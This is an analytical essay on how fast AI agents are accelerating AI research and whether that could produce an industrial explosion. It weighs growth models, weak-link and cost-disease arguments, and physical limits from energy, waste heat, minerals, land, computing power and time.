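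On a rough curve through these figures, the 50 percent horizon rises from just under an hour in March to a little over two hours in October. That is about a tenth of the longest horizon on METR's tasks, so Naam seems right that the test results overstate what agents can do unaided in a real laboratory. The horizon doubles about every five months on this curve, which is slower than METR's figure but still fast. Naam finds much slower growth at 80 percent success, which may be the more useful standard for someone who wants to hand over a task without having to redo much of it. I would not put much weight on the curve, because it has only two points per month and researchers may delegate harder work as the agents improve.

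Agents' success varies widely by type of work. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a researcher divided her time equally among these three types of work, and each success saved all the time the task would have taken her, she would work about 1.9 times as fast. If agents became perfect at monitoring but didn't improve at anything else, she would work only about 2.1 times as fast, which illustrates Thorstad's point about bottlenecks on a small scale.

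OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, up 62 percent in a month. In September the research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The companies and questions differ, but asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder than asking them to name a multiple.

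Anthropic estimates that its AI, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

### Choosing experiments

Besides running training jobs, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth the chips they use. Skill at this may matter more for an intelligence explosion than faster coding. If a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, an AI that learns the same thing from fewer experiments makes that shortage less of a constraint. Models still lag behind people in a related kind of judgement. Anthropic's TASTE test involves choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.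 Across 92 pairs, the best model in the original test agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. After reading METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't present this as its official finding.

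McCandlish didn't take a position on this in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering how fast its AI was progressing and where the company stood in relation to the policy. METR's estimate of a doubling covers all causes, so someone could accept it and still doubt that AI alone had done enough to reach the threshold.

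### A feedback loop or a bigger budget

Progress could speed up because a company buys more chips and pays for more agents, but it would then stop accelerating when the budget stopped growing. In a closed feedback loop, better AI would keep speeding up research even if the company never bought another chip, and people would no longer be needed in the process. Anthropic uses "closing the loop" for a future stage in which agents can build and train models themselves.

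METR's finding about training compute is the most direct evidence on this. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. If the overall rate of progress then doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, the whole increase must have come from better methods, and progress from them must have tripled.

It could still explain some of the rest, because companies also use chips for experiments and to run the agents. OpenAI's figures show a 62 percent rise in agent use in one month, which may reflect better agents but also means a large increase in the computing bill. Only the gains from using each chip better count toward a feedback loop that could run on a fixed stock of chips.

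In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful labour.

Compute could become a bottleneck at the second step. Some economists expect progress to follow whichever input grows more slowly, so extra labour would achieve little without faster growth in compute. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest version of this view, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he always considered more plausible. He has also become slightly more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of effort produces, since some recent gains seem to have come from a period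 when improvements were easier to find.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". I think this is about right. A single doubling could be a one-time gain from researchers learning to use agents well. A self-sustaining loop would have to raise the pace again with each new generation of models, and a year of data is too short to show whether that will happen. The most useful new evidence would be a company's rate of progress alongside all the compute it used for training, experiments and agents.

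Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress didn't keep accelerating, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

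## From better AI to more goods

Faster AI research doesn't by itself produce houses or food, so for an intelligence explosion to make people richer in any ordinary sense, AI would have to change what happens in factories, mines and building sites. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research group Forethought, describe how this might happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI improves technology of every kind, robots take over physical work, and eventually robots and factories build more robots and factories without human help. They call this an industrial explosion.

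### Better designs, then automated labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They use the same kind of research equation as the standard model of an intelligence explosion, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. Because β is much larger than λ, ideas quickly get harder to find, and progress at ten times the usual pace would require research effort to grow roughly 600-fold over the decade. They conservatively project that AI would increase research effort ten-million-fold.

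Much research is physical, though, and more thinking can't shorten a trial in which patients have to take a drug for two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this. They treat thinking as 70 percent of research, and find that if laboratories and equipment didn't grow, AI's contribution would have to grow about 43 percent faster to sustain the same pace of progress. They expect mathematics and simulation-heavy fields to advance much faster than particle physics or drug development, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

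Better designs raise output even if people do all the building, but the number of people then limits output. Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. Some remote jobs already demand real-time control and spatial reasoning, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. If he is right, the machinery has been good enough for decades but has lacked a cheap and competent operator.

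That may be premature. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder also says current AI is not close to doing everything a remote worker does, so his argument is about what would happen if it could.

Price is probably a smaller obstacle. The company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. Solar panels became about 20 percent cheaper each time cumulative production doubled. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold rise in cumulative production would cut their cost by 97.5 percent.

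### How fast machines could multiply

If a workshop has 100 machines and 100 people, each of whom can run one machine, another 100 machines would add nothing because nobody could run them. Whole economies are more flexible, but they have a similar problem, which is one reason they don't put most of their output into new equipment. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

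If the machines ran themselves, a second hundred would double the workshop's output, and some of that output could be more machines. The stock would then grow like savings that earn interest:

growth rate = s × a − d

Here a is the number of new machines each machine can make in a year, counting the mines and power stations it depends on. The share of output that goes into new machines is s, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose the whole stock can copy itself in a year, so a is 1, and a tenth of it wears out each year. If all output goes into new machines, the stock doubles about every nine months. If half does, it doubles every 21 months, and if only a fifth does, every seven years. If copying takes two years instead of one, the stock needs 21 months to double even when all output goes into new machines. As long as s stays the same, the output of everything else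 doubles at the same pace as the machines.

A great deal therefore depends on how long machines take to reproduce themselves. One rough guide is how soon a robot would pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot, working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, would do so in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse use more cautious figures and get just under six months. But both estimates assume today's wages, and robot labour would become less valuable as robots became plentiful. Earning back a robot's price also doesn't produce the steel, chips and factory space needed to build another.

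Binder therefore turned to input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can grow. Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, replaced workers with robots and computer chips, and kept production methods otherwise unchanged. This economy could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

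In a more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder notes that the result is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar at Forethought. He also estimates that output would double in just over two years even if robots cost ten times as much, AI needed ten times as much computing to replace a worker, and factories kept their current operating hours.

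None of this assumes new technology. Binder's central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* is a doubling every four to eight months if companies redesigned production around robots. With fixed technology, the percentage growth rate would be constant, so growth would be very fast but only exponential. It would become explosive if the growing population of AI systems also kept making the machines more efficient, because twice as many factories would then produce more than twice as much.

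These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Today's economy makes few robots, and much of its output is services such as restaurant meals. From this starting point, Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity supply to take about four years. Investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings.

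Chips may be a weak point in the calculation. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that doubling advanced chip production every year might be very hard at any level of spending. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that building more capacity could compensate for long lead times. But he conceded that a chip bottleneck might not show up in his tables because they group chips into a larger industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, he identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

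### Cost disease and weak links

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so that a standstill in medicine needn't hold it back. Many growth economists think the slowest field matters much more than that.

Their argument goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. A hairdresser serves about as many customers a day as a century ago, but hairdressers' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs. Haircuts therefore become expensive compared with factory goods, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. American farms, by contrast, became so productive that they now account for less than 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces.

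Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another. A task that nobody has managed to speed up is a weak link that limits total output.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Let

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

where A is the amount of work that machines do and B is the amount of work that only people can do. Both start at 1. If B stays there while A grows, the results are as follows:

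| A | Output | Share of spending that goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| infinite | 2 | 0% |

Even infinite productivity in A would only double output. As A becomes plentiful, its price falls so far that people spend almost nothing on it, and further improvements add little to output.

This example has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another, and below one, each input is hard to do without. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the general rule. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

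(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They apply it to software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, and to all cognitive labour, which they put at about a third. The last two rows of this table extend the calculation:

| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
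| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With σ at 0.5, automating 90 percent of the economy can increase output at most tenfold, and only full automation removes the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which the same automation would less than triple output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a more pessimistic calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

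Decent evidence supports a low elasticity. The studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that σ can't be higher than this. Spending on computers also points to a low elasticity. Computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent at its peak around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would probably have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper.

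But the ceiling depends heavily on σ. At a σ of 0.7, the ceiling for 90 percent automation would be above 200 instead of 2.7. Nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where machines could do nine-tenths of the work almost for free, and estimates from much smaller changes may not apply.

Automation can achieve a lot despite weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. In their model, switching a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because companies switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people.

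Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". Their results are sensitive to this estimate. If automation had spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and humans improved in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### When machines take over the remaining tasks

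The ceilings above assume a fixed list of automated tasks. But the tasks that hold output back are also the most profitable to automate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that these weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that learns from data and finds that, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data. Automation therefore keeps spreading beyond the easy tasks.

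People can also move to the remaining tasks. In the example with A and B, suppose people did all the work at first and machines then took over A completely. If everyone who used to do A moved to B, B would double and output would rise to 4 instead of 2. With 90 percent of tasks automated, each remaining task would have ten times as many people, and output could rise at most a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Binder makes a similar point about tasks that can't replace one another at all. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

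This is a strong reply where labour is scarce, though retraining millions of people as electricians or nurses would take time. It doesn't help with shortages of land, energy or permits.

Jones and Tonetti do let workers move between tasks when they simulate growth over time, and growth still accelerates slowly. They attribute this to weak links: even when machines do most tasks, the tasks that people still do hold back output, because people improve slowly. How long output is held back depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In their model, if labour's share of income holds steady, growth rises by about 1.4 percentage points for each 1 percent of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Their business-as-usual simulation starts with machines taking over 1.7 percent a year. At 20 percent a year, automation would add nearly 30 percentage points to growth.

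Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to speed up about that much. The blog argues that the historical rate is a poor guide because past machines each did one job, while what AI learns on one task now transfers to others. It predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would mostly be in things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering.

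Experience with self-driving cars suggests that automation can be slow. Jones points out that they are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 contest for driverless vehicles. The last few tasks in a job can also be the hardest to automate, because somebody has to decide what is worth doing and check that the machine did it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be the cost of having people verify AI's work. Better AI might check its own work, but people would then need a reason to trust its checks.

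Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may keep doing for decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. These tasks matter a lot to the people who need them, but probably only rewiring has much to do with building factories. Binder says that whether AI can replace babysitters is irrelevant to how fast physical production can grow. He measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP.

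That explains part of the disagreement. If A in the example were physical goods and grew a millionfold, GDP would only double, and each side would have been right about the quantity it was measuring. The physical quantity is usually more useful for judging whether everyone could have a house, but much less useful to someone who needs nursing care that robots can't provide.

### Forecasts from almost nothing to 30 percent a year

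American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones thinks AI might only sustain that rate for a while longer, or might raise it a great deal.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives one of the lower estimates. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that he expects AI to raise productivity by a total of at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and by less than 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives the usual reasons for such caution: companies can profitably automate only some tasks, and most evidence on savings comes from the easier ones. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Binder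 objects that low estimates like Acemoglu's assume AI stays at its 2023 level for a decade, which now looks like a serious flaw.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 in this fast case, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer version of the fast case, from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

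*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether economic growth could become about ten times as fast. One of the authors' main reasons why it could is that AI workers, unlike people, can increase in number as the economy grows. More output pays for more workers as well as more machines, and some of those workers produce ideas that make all the others more productive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that growth could be 30 percent a year or more, and Bayesian Investor expects at least that by 2040. Income doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth, in under six years at 13 percent, and in about two years and eight months at 30 percent.

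The forecasters disagree less about economics than this range suggests. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. But even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation won't happen. I think that is mostly right. An economist who expects 2.5 percent growth and an engineer who expects 30 percent could accept the same economic model and disagree only about whether robots will be able to rewire a house by 2032 or by 2070.

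### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of explosive growth in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that information technology could set off such growth only if it were a good substitute for other inputs. The signs would include faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology in the economy's capital. He concluded from his tests that a singularity was not near.

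The figures in Jones and Tonetti allow a rough update to 2023. Productivity in American private business has grown by an average of 1.2 percent a year since 1950, after accounting for increases in labour and equipment, and the long-run growth of income per person shows no lasting acceleration. Capital's share of income, however, was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. If it kept rising at the pace since 2000, it would take about 150 years to reach 100 percent. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, which counts against easy substitution.

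On these measures, the economy wasn't approaching a singularity in 2023. But the figures end before AI agents could do a day's work in software, so they are weak evidence about the economy of 2026. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also show that such tests can reveal little about the distant future. In their slower scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything grows at almost the same rate for 75 years as one that never does.

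Their faster scenario would be easier to spot, because growth starts at about twice the historical rate and, in Jones's newer version, is above 7 percent by 2030. An industrial explosion of the kind Binder describes should show up even earlier, because investors rushing to build the first automated factories would push up the prices of machine tools and the wages of construction workers.

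## What machines cannot multiply

Even if robots and factories doubled every year, some things would not. In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, Pueyo traces the cost of water and housing back to four inputs: raw materials, energy, land and human work. Full automation would remove the human work. How far prices then fell would depend on the other three, and on computing power and time.

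### Information and manufactured goods

Information is already closer to free than any other good. Most of the cost of a song or a program lies in making the first copy, and AI could do much of that work too. The remaining cost would be mostly legal. A commenter on *Post-scarcity is bullshit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that prices depend on social structure, not on how plentiful a good could be. The commenter's examples are software and films, which people could copy without limit. Owners can still charge for them because copyright stops others from selling copies.

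AI fits this pattern only partly. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI systems as expensive to develop and cheap to replicate. But every new answer takes chip time, which is why the median OpenAI researcher could use $2,400 worth of AI in a day. Once an AI has found a proof, anyone can copy it for free, but finding the next proof takes more chip time.

The price of a manufactured good today covers wages throughout the supply chain, plus materials, energy and machinery. Without the wages, much of the remaining price would be for the energy needed to turn ore into metal and oil into plastic, which has a thermodynamic minimum. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, making a kilogram of steel takes about 13 megajoules, against a physical minimum of 6.6. For aluminium the figures are 76 and 29. The best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about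 two of the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that.

Even if making something takes a minimum amount of energy, its price can still fall as energy gets cheaper. The least energy that could produce a tonne of steel is about 1,800 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $90 at five cents a kilowatt-hour and $9 at half a cent. So ordinary manufactured goods could become nearly free if energy did and the raw materials didn't run out.

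### Energy

Sunlight costs nothing, so the price of solar power is the price of panels, cables, batteries and the people who install them. Binder sketches a system that robots might build instead, using panels of thin plastic film that weigh about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll the film out over the ground and replace it every year. The system would generate the energy that went into making it in about ten days, even including its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, compared with about a year for today's silicon panels. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

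However cheap the film became, it would still need sunlit land. At a sunny site, it would deliver an average of about 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts world energy use at 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or about 2,400 watts per person. Supplying that would take 60 square metres of film per person. Giving everyone ten times as much energy would require covering about 3 percent of the world's land, and a hundred times as much would require covering a third. Covering all the world's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts.

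The total sunlight that Earth absorbs is much larger. The physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, gives the inputs. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, Earth reflects 29.3 percent of it, and the planet presents a disc of about 128 million square kilometres to the Sun. That comes to roughly 120,000 terawatts, or 6,000 times current energy use. If energy use grows at a rate g, the number of years it takes to grow by a factor F is

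years = ln(F) / ln(1 + g)

Growth by a factor of 6,000 takes about 33 years at 30 percent a year and about 380 years at 2.3 percent, which is close to the historical rate for energy. Starting from 18 terawatts, as Murphy does, adds less than six months to the first figure and about five years to the second.

Nuclear or fusion power could in principle exceed the supply of sunlight, but it would run into another limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, call an inevitable consequence of the laws of thermodynamics. Earth gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. The last column below applies Murphy's formula to energy that doesn't come from sunlight falling on Earth. (Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.)

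| World energy use | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2.3% growth | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW | 16 | 180 | 0.6°C |
| 6,000 TW | 22 | 251 | 3°C |
| 12,000 TW | 24 | 281 | 6°C |
| 120,000 TW | 33 | 383 | 48°C |

The formula is crude and omits greenhouse gases from burning fuel. But it suggests that an economy running on fusion and growing at 30 percent a year would make Earth dangerously hot about a decade before the economy used as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun.

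All these dates assume that energy use grows in proportion to output. But the energy used per dollar of world output has been falling by about 1.1 percent a year. If that continued while output grew at 30 percent a year, energy use would match absorbed sunlight after about 35 years instead of 33. A one-time tenfold improvement in efficiency would delay that point by less than nine years, although at 2.3 percent growth it would delay it by a century. Murphy doubts that most technologies can still become ten times more efficient. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit.

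Murphy thinks output cannot keep growing without extra energy, even through better software, medicine and art. He imagines an economy that grows tenfold every century while physical production, at first half of the total, stops growing. After 200 years, physical goods would make up only 0.5 percent of the economy. Food and energy would then be so close to free, he argues, that one person could buy them all and raise the price.

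This is less absurd than he makes it sound, because half of the original economy is the same amount as 0.5 percent of one a hundred times larger. Total spending on physical goods would stay the same, and only incomes would have risen. A stronger version of his argument uses the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. If people can't easily replace food and energy with software, spending on these capped goods takes up a growing share of income, and growth slows. Either way, the economy could become hundreds of times larger than today's in physical terms before reaching the limit, which leaves plenty of room to feed and house everyone.

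### Minerals

The cost of a metal depends heavily on how much rock miners have to move. Producing a tonne of copper requires moving about 200 tonnes of rock. Automated mines would still need energy and machinery to crush it, and would need more of both as the best ores ran out. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that over the first several doublings of the economy, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. With fully automated production, the extra equipment would lengthen the economy's doubling time of about ten and a half months by little more than a week.

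Oil is a more serious problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building the machinery for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the rest. The economy would then have to switch to solar or nuclear power. At the costs projected for 2030, that switch would slow its growth by roughly 40 percent.

Solar power has its own mineral limits. Binder compares the needs of his design with the US Geological Survey's figures for 2026. At about 100 terawatts, the design would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, meaning deposits that companies can profitably mine now. Iodine could come from seawater at a higher cost, and other designs should be able to avoid caesium. Tin reserves would run out before 1,000 terawatts.

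Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the land, but by his own figures it would probably become one sooner. Each 1,000 terawatts takes about 880 million tonnes of copper, and known resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, total 1,500 million tonnes. These would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, with panels on a little over a quarter of the land. That is still 85 times as much energy as the world uses now. Unlike energy, copper can also be recycled from old panels.

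### Resources in space

The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as Earth absorbs. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, Murphy calculates, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. At 30 percent growth, that would take about 117 years, 84 years after energy use had matched the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Most of the industry would have to be in space because, as Murphy points out on his blog, Do the Math, generating that much power on Earth would make the planet's surface hotter than the Sun's.

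Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed can reach at most a volume that grows with the cube of time. If resources are evenly spread, the amount within its reach grows at an annual rate of 3 divided by the number of years since it set out, which is 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a millennium. No technology could keep physical output growing at 30 percent a year for very long.

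Space would still add enormous resources by ordinary standards. Mines and power stations there could spare land on Earth and keep their waste heat away from the planet. Orbital habitats might also provide somewhere to live, but they wouldn't make more room in a particular city such as Paris.

### Land and location

Nobody produced land, so it has no production cost. Its price depends on what people will pay to be in one place instead of another. A plot near jobs, shops and friends can cost thousands of times as much as a plot of the same size in a desert. Economists use the word "rent" for the income from owning something in fixed supply, whether or not the owner has a tenant.

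Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for the building and half for the plot, and robots cut the cost of the building by 90 percent. If the price of the plot stays the same, the house costs $220,000. But each buyer has saved $180,000, and they all still want to live on the same street. If they spend all the savings outbidding one another, the house costs $400,000 again, and the gain goes to whoever owned the land.

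Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) argue in their commentary, *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, that scarcity only moves from one thing to another. But in the main model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), rents rise only if automation still frees up resources after people buy more in response to lower prices.

For example, suppose a household spends $50,000 a year on goods, and the prices of those goods fall by 90 percent. If it buys the same amount as before, it has $45,000 left over to bid for land. If it buys five times as much, it has $25,000 left, and if it buys ten times as much, it has nothing left. So cheaper goods can make land more expensive, but they don't have to.

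Automation could also create more good locations, because robots could build taller apartment blocks, dig railway tunnels and drive people to work while they sleep. Pueyo calls building regulations an artificial form of scarcity, and where they are the main obstacle to housing, changing the law could help more than automation. But some locations have no substitute, and construction can't give everyone a house next door to their grandchildren. A tower that gives 500 families a view of a park may also block the view of the 50 families behind it.

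### Computing power and the choices of a superintelligence

AI needs chips, data centres and electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that a server with its share of a data centre costs about $425,000, uses about 12 kilowatts and could do the work of more than a hundred people. Automation could make the server much cheaper, but it would still need silicon and power. At that estimate, all the energy the world uses today could run about 25 AI workers for every living person. This number is very uncertain because plausible figures for the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000.

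Chips might not stay expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* concludes that computing power earns a lasting rent only while a shortage of it limits what people can do. If companies built more chips than they had useful work for, the price of using one would fall towards the cost of running it.

At present they are a long way from that. According to an essay from the Mises Institute, a free-market research organisation, leading AI companies have to divide their chips between training larger models, safety research, serving customers and scientific experiments. The essay also argues that efficiency gains don't relieve the pressure on chips, because more capable models lead people to try more ambitious things.

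A superintelligence would have the same problem. Suppose it has 1,300 chips to divide between cancer research and flood forecasting, and both projects have diminishing returns: x chips produce 60√x units of benefit in cancer research and 40√x in flood forecasting. The best division is 900 chips for cancer and 400 for floods, because the last chip in each project then adds about 1 unit. Moving a chip either way would lose slightly more than it gained.

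That 1 unit is the opportunity cost of a chip. Even if the superintelligence is certain it has found the best division, each chip it gives to cancer research makes the flood forecast slightly worse. With 100 times as many chips, the best division is 90,000 and 40,000, and the opportunity cost falls to 0.1. It falls further with every increase but never reaches zero, because in this example another chip always helps a little. It would reach zero only if the superintelligence ran out of projects that an extra chip could improve.

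A superintelligence might discover how to do the same cancer research with a hundredth of the chips, which would free the rest. But it would probably also think of new projects to use them for, and some of these might be worth more than any that people had already thought of. Resources from space would not remove the need to choose either. A reader commenting on *Positive visions for AI* points out that the matter and energy in the universe can support only a limited amount of computing, which people living in simulations would have to divide among themselves.

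Still, an opportunity cost can be too small for anyone to care about. If a superintelligence cures a disease and only has to settle for a forecast accurate to the minute instead of the second, it has made a choice in Robbins's sense, but few patients would consider the medicine scarce.

### Time

The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make Money Obsolete* lists the time of skilled surgeons, experienced trial lawyers and sought-after performers among the things AI can't expand. But most patients want a successful operation and would accept a machine that was better at it, so automation could make surgery plentiful even if surgeons' hours stayed the same. People who come to see a particular singer are less likely to accept a replacement. How many other services are like the singer's depends on what people want from one another.

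People's time to enjoy what machines produce is also limited. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has about 5,840 waking hours a year and might spend 2,000 of them at work. If machines did all the work, her free time would increase by about half, but only once. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would keep doubling its output, and it would soon offer her far more films, meals and journeys than she had time to enjoy.

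### Tyssedal's case against abundance

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, of the University of Bergen, argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. The paper is part of his research on goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, housing in cities, attractive jobs and high status.

Better machines run into a different obstacle with each of these. Robots could plant a forest, but a newly planted forest isn't pristine. They could build more flats, but not more land in the centre of an old city. Automation might reduce the number of attractive jobs, because people may no longer find a job worth doing if a machine does it better. High status is a positional good, meaning that its value comes from ranking above others, so not everyone can have it. None of these obstacles depends on how intelligent the machines are, so a more optimistic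 forecast of AI progress would do little to weaken the case that some things will stay scarce.

The most convincing response is to accept all this but deny that it matters much. *The Mirage of Abundance* is a strong objection to the claim that nothing will be scarce, but most serious predictions of abundance are weaker than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, foresees "enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". The word "material" excludes most of Tyssedal's examples. If everyone had excellent food, medicine and housing, and still competed for flats in the old town, the world would be abundant in the sense that matters most to people who are now poor.

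Supplying everyone with ten times today's energy would take only about 3 percent of the world's land, which gives this response some support. But the response works only for the weaker claim. Billionaires can have a house on an unspoilt coast with nobody else in sight, and eight billion people can't all have that, however cheap houses become.

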